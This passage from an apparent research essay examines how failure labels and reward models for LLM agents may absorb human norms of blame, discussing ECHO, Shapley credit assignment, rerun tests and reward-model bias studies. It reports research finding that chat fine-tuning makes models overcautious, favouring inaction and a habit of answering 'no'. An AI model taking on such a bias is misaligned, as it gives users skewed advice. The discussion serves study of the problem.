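| New error | The agent violates a requirement when visible information should have prevented it | 1 and 5 | Penalty |
| Inherited consequence | The agent carries an earlier error forward before it could have noticed | 2 | None |
| Missed correction | The agent could see the problem and fix it, but didn't | 3 | Penalty |
| Successful correction | The agent fixes the problem, and the results confirm it | 4 | Limited credit |

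The judge first reads the whole run and proposes events. It then assesses up to eight actions separately, seeing only what the agent could see when it acted. Up to six come from its own proposals. The other two are actions it didn't propose, picked by a fixed rule unrelated to their content, so ECHO may find errors that the first reading missed.

This treatment of ignorance resembles people's leniency toward someone who breaks a rule unknowingly. It also makes sense for training, since an agent can't learn to react to information it doesn't have. Removing the separate assessment reduced performance more than removing any other component Diao and colleagues tested.

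ECHO next divides the damage. Each task has a list of requirements whose weights add up to 1. An unmet requirement counts at full weight if the damage is permanent and at half weight if it is reversible. Suppose the right item and the right payment method each have a weight of 0.5. The wrong item was reversible, so the damage is 0.25, and steps 1 and 3 each take half of that. The basic weight of an error is then

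$$w = 0.25 \times d + 0.75 \times (\text{its share of the damage})$$

where $d$ is 1 if the step was a distinct defect in its own right. ECHO increases the weight if the error spread to other requirements, and scales the weights down if necessary so that the penalties in one run never exceed 0.5 in total. It also limits the credit for repairing a self-made error to half the penalty for making it, so that the agent can't profit from breaking things and fixing them.

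Unlike most failure labels, the formula has separate terms for doing something wrong and for the damage. But it can assign damage only to steps that the judge considers wrong. Suppose a single agent writes itself a vague plan, which nothing forbids, and later skips a required test. The task has one requirement, the failure is permanent, and either a better plan or the test would have prevented it. ECHO gives the skipped test a penalty of 0.5 and the plan no penalty. If the instructions had also required a detailed plan, each step would get a penalty of 0.25, assuming both errors spread equally.

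So a rule about the plan halves the penalty for skipping the test. This is the superseding effect again, produced here by an accounting rule. The effect is also more extreme than in the necessity and sufficiency model of people's judgments, which lowers the rule-follower's rating but not to zero.

Training still affects the permitted plan to some extent, because the reward for the whole task applies to every action. If runs with vague plans fail more often than other attempts at the same task, the agent will gradually learn to plan better, though more slowly than it learns to run the test.

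The equal split is a convention, adopted because of the same identification problem as in the pen case. Diao and colleagues point out that a run with two errors, $E_1$ and $E_2$, and a failure $F$ fits both $F = E_1 \lor E_2$, where either error was enough to cause the failure, and $F = E_1 \land E_2$, where both were needed. Correcting $E_1$ alone would have prevented the failure only in the second case.

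The experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 92 retail and airline tasks. At both sizes, the ECHO method had the highest score on five of six tool-use benchmarks, leading the best competing model by 0.40 to 8.12 points. On the sixth, it trailed by less than a point at both sizes.

Comparing ECHO with simpler ways of penalizing errors in the same model is more informative. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the larger model scored 9.51 points higher with ECHO than with only the reward for the whole task. Penalizing just the first error achieved about 70% of that gain. On a second benchmark, penalizing every error achieved about half of ECHO's gain. Telling the agent roughly where it went wrong therefore helps a lot, and assigning responsibility carefully helps further.

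Every alternative that Diao and colleagues tested either penalized errors or used only the final reward. None penalized a permitted step that contributed to the failure, so the results can't show whether ignoring such steps hurts training.

Human judgment enters ECHO when two annotators review samples of the judge's verdicts, which are sorted into six categories. ECHO uses a category in training only if its error rate is very probably below 10%. With the minimum of 50 reviewed verdicts, a single error excludes the category. But the annotators can catch only what they regard as errors, so if they think a permitted plan deserves no penalty, they will pass verdicts that give it none.

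### Normality in a formula for credit

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* deliberately builds a kind of norm into its mathematics. It lists four conditions that any causal method of assigning credit should meet. The first three are that actions that didn't affect the outcome get no credit, actions that did affect it get some, and larger effects earn more. The fourth, "causal normality", depends on the *baseline*, the behaviour with which the method compares an action. An action gets more credit if, under the baseline, a different action that would have changed the outcome was more likely. The paper calls these conditions "axioms embedded in human credit assignment systems", but cites no experiments on people.

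The pen case shows how the condition compares with what people do. The method replaces the acts with baseline behaviour one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each replacement changes the expected outcome. Suppose neither person sees what the other does. If the baseline follows the rule, let the professor take a pen 20% of the time and the assistant 80%, the same illustrative numbers as before. Replacing the professor's act first lowers the chance of a shortage from 1 to 0.2. Replacing it after the assistant's lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.16. The average drop is

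$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 + 0.64) = 0.72$$

and the same calculation gives the assistant 0.12. If the baseline instead follows habit, so that both take a pen 80% of the time, each gets 0.18. The table compares these credits with the ratings from the necessity and sufficiency model, giving the professor's number first.

| Structure | Credit, baseline follows the rule | Credit, baseline follows habit | Necessity and sufficiency model |
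|---|---|---|---|
| Both acts needed | 0.72, 0.12 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.96, 0.36 |
| Either act enough | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.80 |

When both acts are needed and the baseline follows the rule, the condition shifts credit in the same direction as the human effect. The rule-breaker gets more credit for the shortage, and the rule-follower gets less because someone else broke the rule. When either act is enough, the two people get equal credit. In that case, making an act less normal raises its credit, while the model of human judgment predicts a lower rating. That prediction mostly failed to replicate for broken rules.

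During training, *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* uses the agent's own current behaviour as the baseline, so "normal" is a statistical norm, meaning what this agent usually does. A rule matters only if it changes the agent's habits, so the professor gets no extra blame for breaking a rule he breaks every day.

A different baseline can change the credit considerably. In one small game, an agent must collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the baseline is random behaviour, nearly every step of a perfect run gets similar credit, but if it is a program that can already walk to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none. A developer who used a rulebook as the baseline would reintroduce the prescriptive norm, but would at least do so openly.

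### Correcting violations or contributions

There is a good case for labels that name the violation as the cause. A developer wrote the instruction to run the test for a reason, and an agent that ignores it will probably cause other failures too. The correction is also clear, whereas "write less vague instructions" could mean many things. Training the planning agent to write very long instructions in case the coding agent skips its tests would slow every successful run.

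The opposing argument is that instructions never cover everything. Much of the difference between good and poor agents comes from their choices among permitted actions, such as how to divide a task or when to ask for help. If labelers blame a failure on a violation whenever there is one, these choices get corrected less than their effects justify.

How much this matters depends on whether training can fix the step that gets the blame. Suppose the planning agent is vague in 40% of runs and the coding agent independently skips the test in 50%. If the program breaks only when both happen, it breaks in 20% of runs. Suppose also that annotators always label the skipped test as the cause. If training stops the skipping altogether, the failures disappear and the labels do no harm. If training only halves the skipping, 10% of runs still fail, and annotators still blame the coding agent. Halving the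 vague instructions as well would reduce failures to 5%. If the coding agent belongs to another company, annotators are blaming the one component the developer can't change.

The causal structure also matters. If either problem alone is enough to break the program, 70% of runs fail, and 40% still fail after the skipping stops. But this case partly corrects itself, because nobody has skipped a test in the remaining failures, so annotators who must name someone will probably name the planning agent.

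Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step often didn't make the task succeed. If each label must name an agent, annotators can't record the system's design as the cause.

### Rerunning with one step changed

Who&When and TraceElephant both define their labels by what would have happened if the labeled step had been different, so a developer can check a label by replacing that step and rerunning the task from there.

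Because the agents behave a little differently each time, the developer needs to rerun the task several times with the step corrected and several times with it unchanged. If the task succeeds in 15 of 20 reruns with the correction and 14 of 20 without it, the step made little difference and the original failure was mostly bad luck.

Testing two suspected steps takes four sets of reruns: with neither corrected, with only the first corrected, with only the second corrected, and with both corrected. If correcting either step alone makes the task succeed, the failure required both errors. If the task succeeds only when both are corrected, either error was enough to cause the failure. This method can settle the question that Diao and colleagues could settle only by convention, but it requires 80 reruns per failure if each set has 20.

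Reruns can refute a TraceElephant label more easily than they can confirm it. If failure was inevitable after the labeled step, no continuation from there should succeed, so one genuine success shows that the label is wrong. Twenty failures in a row are weaker evidence, because they are consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%.

Chen and colleagues tried a limited version of this. A language model proposed up to three steps where the error might have occurred and what each should have produced. The system then replayed the run, changed the input at the candidate step to steer the agent away from the error, and checked the next three steps. They stopped there because later randomness and design flaws made the task's final result hard to interpret. The method raised accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 30.3% to 33.3%, and the agent at fault from 65.9% to 66.7%.

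These accuracy figures measure agreement with the human labels, so if a rerun correctly showed that a label was wrong, the benchmark would count the rerun's answer as an error. The share of human labels that a full rerun confirms would be more useful, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report it.

Norms can also affect which steps are rerun. Annotators have an obvious replacement for a step that broke an instruction, but they don't write one for a step that seemed fine. AgenTracer, a 2025 system, has the same limitation. According to Jin and colleagues, it creates labeled failures partly by inserting faults into runs. The developer knows where the inserted step is, but that step is always a fault, so the data has no labels for permitted steps that contributed equally. Rerunning some randomly chosen steps, as ECHO does when it checks two actions the judge didn't propose,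 would help find these permitted steps.

None of these six papers varied whether a step broke a norm while holding its contribution to the failure fixed, so they can't show how much norms affect failure labels. Studies outside this group may have measured the effect. TraceElephant would suit a comparison of two groups of annotators who see the same log under different rules, because it records each agent's instructions and includes software for rerunning the systems. Researchers could use the reruns to pick failures where two steps mattered equally, then change one sentence in the agents' instructions shown to half the annotators.

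## Evidence from reward models and written training rules

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on causal attributions and then tested it for the norm effect, so nobody knows whether reward models learn norms this way. The closest evidence comes from studies of which replies raters choose, what a reward model inherits from its base language model, and how fine-tuning changes moral judgments.

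### What preference data can teach

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that explain people's choices in seven widely used preference datasets. For each pair of replies, they computed a list of numbers describing how the two texts differed. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-describes each list using a few features at a time. It learned 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

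On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots' replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's win rate by 14 points. Raters' moral views clearly affect preference data, but the direction of the effect differs between datasets, so a reward model trained on a mixture of them may not learn any single norm.

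None of the 20 features that Movva and colleagues list as examples is about cause or blame. This is weak evidence that raters don't care about either, because a method with only 32 features per dataset would easily miss something that comes up in one conversation in a thousand. They also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, and developers most often need to know which step was at fault when a program fails.

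They distinguish *measurable* preferences from *expressed* ones. A dataset can only measure a preference about something that differs between the two replies. If both reports on the missing pens name the professor, a reward model can't learn whom to name from the rater's choice, however strongly the rater feels about the rule.

Some of the listed features could matter indirectly. Reddit users favored definitive, unqualified answers (by 8 points), and raters in HH-RLHF disfavored replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question (by 14). Raters with these tastes might choose a report that names one culprit over one that says both acts mattered equally, even if they had no opinion about the rule. But this taste isn't universal, since asserting definite opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values.

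*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a feature in a reward model that responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and is more active in replies people prefer. So a reward model can represent moral considerations, but this doesn't show that they affect how it scores causal claims.

Norms can enter a reward model more directly when developers train it on written critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two replies before choosing one. They found that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. To address this, they give the model extra reward when the main points of its critique match those of a human critique.

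Wang and colleagues give an example with two replies about what caused the French Revolution. One lists economic crisis, inequality, Enlightenment ideas and war debts. The other mainly blames Louis XVI's weakness, and the human critique calls this inaccurate. The king's weakness may well have contributed, so the critic is partly objecting to the reply treating it as the main cause. Here the critic favored background conditions over a person, but a critique saying that the professor shouldn't have taken a pen would enter training in the same way. Wang and colleagues didn't test for norms, but their method would make norms easier to find because a developer can read the critiques.

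### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which may already show a norm effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting model can strongly influence the reward model's scores. The study had ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The differences were moderate ($d$ between 0.40 and 0.43).

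These reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same 77,000 preference pairs and the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training and did not close. In runs with a second dataset, about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to reduce the difference. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after that many pairs.

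A norm effect in a reward model's causal judgments could therefore come from its base model, and a developer who switched to labels about causal structure might need many of them to remove it. However, ranking one-word answers is very different from judging a failed program. Llama-based models also ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, but they wouldn't necessarily blame a rule-breaker more.

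Christian and colleagues also use a formula that needs no reward model. If training turned model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$, the change is what we would expect if training had rewarded answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer and $\beta$ sets the scale. They used it to compare Llama with Gemma, but it could also compare a model before and after chat training. Suppose that the earlier version is twice as likely to name the professor as the assistant, and the later version is eight times as likely. The implied reward for naming the professor is then higher by $\beta \ln 4$, or about $1.4\beta$. If the odds stayed at two to one, the model would have a norm effect that chat training hadn't changed. This is a cheap test, but it combines everything that happened between the two versions, including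 any training that didn't use a reward model.

### Fine-tuning and the preference for inaction

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the best evidence that fine-tuning can change moral judgments in ways nobody planned. The paper examines *omission bias*, a tendency to favor doing nothing, typically because harm from acting seems worse than equal harm from not acting. In the first study, four language models and 285 people in the United States considered 22 dilemmas, 13 of them moral. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did.

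A second study, with 474 people, replicated this and found another bias. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The models could be asked whether you should leave the call to help, or whether you should stay on the call rather than help. Someone who always prefers inaction would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, but the models tended to answer "no" to both. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases in the models again.

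Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues used their fourth study to look for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version didn't, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. They concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots.

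Centaur is the most relevant of the three for causal labels because it learned from people's behavior in experiments, and answering "who caused it?" is much more like taking part in an experiment than like rating a chatbot's reply. Training on people's answers doesn't always exaggerate a bias. But people's causal answers already contain the norm effect, and a model could copy it without exaggerating it.

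This evidence comes from only one family of models. Chat training usually combines example answers with preference comparisons, so the evidence can't show that a reward model was responsible. Favoring inaction also differs from the norm effect because it concerns what someone should do, not what caused an outcome.

Later work suggests that the bias varies a lot between models. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one version of a scenario about an injured deer, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering only if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them. A model counts as biased if it chooses not to intervene in either version. The rate of bias ranged from 6% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, and in three families of models, the larger model had the lower rate. Lee and colleagues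 didn't study how training affects the bias.

Their measure can't distinguish omission bias from a habit of saying "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. A model that answered "no" to everything would score 100%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean toward "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. A test for the norm effect should therefore not depend only on yes-or-no questions, because if "no" clears the assistant, a bias toward "no" could look like a response to the rule.

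### Measuring one attribute with RATE

To find out whether a reward model responds to a broken rule, we need to change the rule and nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a method for problems of this kind. Let $W$ be an attribute of a reply, such as a positive tone, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be versions of the reply that differ only in whether they have it. The effect of the attribute on the reward $R$ is

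$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $X$ is the prompt. Comparing existing replies with and without the attribute doesn't measure this, because the two groups usually differ in other ways as well. A language model can rewrite a reply to change the attribute, but it tends to change other things at the same time.

In one test, Reber and colleagues looked at whether a movie review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would make it seem that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

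RATE rewrites the review a second time to restore the vowel. The typos stay corrected, and the score is again −5.6. The method compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimates from the other two methods drifted away from zero. With real reward models, RATE found a much smaller effect of length than the simple comparison did, so the well-known tendency of reward models to favor long replies may be partly an artifact of that comparison.

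Applying RATE to norms takes one modification. The rule is usually in the prompt, along with the story or log, and the reply contains the verdict. Reward models learn only from differences between replies to the same prompt, so a developer can't directly compare scores for two different prompts. But the developer can compare gaps. For a log $x$ in which the planning agent was vague and the coding agent skipped a test, let

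$$G(x) = r(x, \text{“the coding agent caused it”}) - r(x, \text{“the planning agent caused it”})$$

A language model first rewrites the log so that skipping the test breaks an instruction, then rewrites that version so that it doesn't. The norm effect on the reward is the difference in $G$ between the two rewrites. Suppose $G$ is 0.2 for the original log, 1.1 for the first rewrite and 0.5 for the second. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would give an effect of 0.9, but RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0.6. The other 0.3 comes from something else the rewriter changed, perhaps how clear it is that nobody ran the test.

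Reber and colleagues prove that their method works under two assumptions, and both are doubtful here. The first is that unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. But a model that adds a violation may also make the agent sound careless, and may not undo this when it removes the violation. The second is that unwanted changes don't alter the effect of the attribute itself. Kirfel and Phillips found that people judge unknowing violations much more leniently, so this assumption fails if the rewriter changes whether the coding agent knew about the instruction.

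For the psychologists' short stories, having a person write both versions is safer. In agents' logs, the tester can often change one line of the instructions by hand and leave the rest alone. RATE is most useful when there are thousands of logs and the rule appears in many places. It is cheap enough to use at that scale, since rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60.

### An experiment that would test absorption

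The missing study would train several reward models that differ only in the question their annotators answered. It would require a large set of new stories and logs, since published ones may already be in a model's training data. Each would describe two acts and an outcome. In half, the outcome would require both acts, and in the other half, either act alone would be enough. A rule would forbid the first act, the second or neither, and would be relevant to the outcome in only some cases.

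One group of annotators would answer "Who caused it?" and could name either person, both or neither. The label for each act would be whether the annotator named the person who did it. Another group would label each act by whether the outcome would have happened without it. A separate reward model would learn to predict each group's labels for a marked act, and its score would serve as a penalty when training an agent.

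A third reward model would learn from "Who caused it?" labels on stories without any rules. It would learn how people use the word "cause" but never see a rule change their answer, so any norm effect it showed would probably come from the language model it started from. For each reward model, the norm effect is

$$N = \bar{s}_{\text{forbidden}} - \bar{s}_{\text{allowed}}$$

the average score of an act when a rule forbids it minus the average score of the same act when it is allowed. Suppose $N$ is 0.12 for the model that saw no rules, 0.30 for the model trained on "Who caused it?" and 0.02 for the model trained on what would have happened otherwise. The causal labels then added 0.18 to an inherited effect of 0.12, and the labels about dependence removed most of the inherited effect. Comparing only the last two models would give 0.28, which overstates what the causal labels added.

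A positive $N$ could still have a dull explanation. In some settings, the training stories should therefore always forbid the same role, so that a model could learn to penalize testers, say, without learning anything about rules. New stories would then show which of these it had learned:

| Test | Model learned only what depended on what | Model absorbed the norm | Model learned to penalize a role |
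|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reversed | Scores stay equal | Higher score moves to the new rule-breaker | Higher score stays with the same role |
| Irrelevant rule added | No change | Rule-breaker's score rises, if annotators' ratings did | No change |
| Either act enough | Both scores low | Gap matches the one in annotators' answers | Same gap as when both acts were needed |

A model that responds only to relevant rules, not to ones like the green cap rule, would have learned something closer to what people endorse on reflection. Where either act alone is enough to cause the outcome, the model should be compared with these annotators' own answers, because researchers disagree about which way norms shift people's judgments.

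Absorption would be likely if the model trained on "Who caused it?" had a clearly larger $N$ than the model that saw no rules, and if its higher scores followed the rule when the rule was reversed. Similar values of $N$ would count against absorption, but only if the annotators' labels showed a norm effect and the model predicted new labels well. Otherwise the labels might have contained no norm effect to learn, or the model might have learned too little from them.

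Christian and colleagues' results suggest repeating all of this with at least two base models and several amounts of data. Adding a reward model trained on the results of actual reruns would also help. If the model trained on people's answers about what would have happened showed a norm effect and the one trained on reruns didn't, that would mean norms had entered the labels despite careful wording, as Alicke would expect.

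The last step would be to train agents on the different reward models. RATE measures how a reward model responds, and Reber and colleagues note that this doesn't show how a model trained on the reward model's scores will behave. The worked pen example implies that an agent in the assistant's position would take the last pen if its penalties came from "Who caused it?" and leave it if they came from what would have happened otherwise.

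### Norms put in on purpose

Some developers deliberately write a norm of responsibility into their training. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, trained an agent to avoid causing harm. The agent, Albert, can camp at a safe site for a reward of 10 or at an easier site for a reward of 20, but a fire at the easier site will burn down the forest. A burned forest carries a penalty of 100. A pyromaniac will burn down the forest wherever Albert camps.

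An ordinary agent learns to camp unsafely, because a total of −80 is better than −90. Herlau's agent pays for the fire only in proportion to its blame. The method first uses a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition to find the causes of the fire. It then measures how far the agent's actions hastened each one:

$$B = 1 - \frac{\text{expected time until the event, given what the agent did}}{\text{longest time the agent could have delayed it}}$$

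The estimated blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. Unsafe camping is therefore worth about $20 - 98.9 = -78.9$ to the agent and safe camping about $10 - 0.2 = 9.8$, so it learns to camp safely. This is a toy problem, and Herlau supplied the causal model by hand.

The method assigns blame, but it doesn't contain the norm effect because its definition of cause has no term for what is normal or permitted. In the pen case, it would count both acts as causes regardless of the rule. If the blame for each act were close to 1, taking a pen would score about $5 - 10 = -5$ for either person, which is correct when both acts are needed. The score would still be about −5 when either act is enough, so the agent would give up a pen without preventing anything. Albert makes the same kind of sacrifice, as Herlau intended, when he camps safely in a forest that will burn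 anyway.

It is also possible to build in normality. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, measure what an agent controlled by comparing what happened with a "normal" world, which they define as the average result of the actions it could have taken. They cite the research by Hitchcock and Knobe and others as their inspiration. They also point out that a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the *advantage*, fits this pattern if "normal" means what the agent usually does:

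$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the agent's usual behavior. Suppose taking a pen is worth −5 and leaving it is worth 0. If the agent takes a pen 80% of the time, $V$ is −4 and the advantage of taking one is −1. If it takes a pen only 20% of the time, $V$ is −1 and the advantage is −4. Taking a pen therefore gets more blame when it is unusual, as in people's judgments. But leaving the pen is better by 5 in both cases, because the same $V$ is subtracted from the values of both actions. Norms can therefore affect how much blame an act receives without changing which act is best, whereas the human ratings in the pen example did change which act was best.

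Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, states norms of responsibility in ordinary language. When a request could lead to harm, Anthropic wants Claude to consider how much its help would add to what is freely available, and whether it would contribute to the harm directly or only as a distant cause. Anthropic also wants Claude to be stricter about direct harm than about harm that happens through someone else's free choice.

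The first of these considerations, how much difference the help would make, concerns causal structure. The others are closer to the gunpowder case, in which the seller was cleared because other people had been negligent. Anthropic lists them separately, so a model could in principle treat a distant contribution as less blameworthy and still report accurately what would have happened without it. There seems to be no published test of whether training on the constitution changes Claude's answers about causation.

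### What "unintended" can mean

A norm in a reward model is clearly unintended when annotators answered a different question from the one the developer asked. The amplified preference for inaction is harder to classify. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers who found it, told Dolan that it came from training on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behavior. Developers may have approved of each cautious reply without wanting a model that answers "no" to both versions of the roommate question, so a norm can be unintended overall even when people endorsed every example of it.

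Behavior alone also doesn't show why an agent leaves the pen. When either act is enough to cause the outcome, an agent trained on Herlau's penalties leaves the pen for no benefit, and so does an assistant trained on norm-dependent ratings. Herlau's agent follows a principle that its designer chose and can defend, while the assistant gives up the pen because someone else broke a rule, a reason that probably no developer would have chosen.

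Removing every trace of a norm isn't neutral. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that correcting a model's cognitive biases means deciding which ones it should keep, and suggests how well a bias works in practice as one criterion. By that criterion, a norm effect most needs correcting where it leads an agent to choose a worse action.

A more direct test is to show the developer two cases that differ only in the rule, with the reward model's score for each. If the developer wouldn't defend the difference in scores, the norm is unintended. This test gives the people who choose the training data the same side-by-side comparison that Güver and Kneer gave their participants. It is easier when the developer has already written the norm down, as Herlau and Anthropic did, because the scores can then be checked against it.
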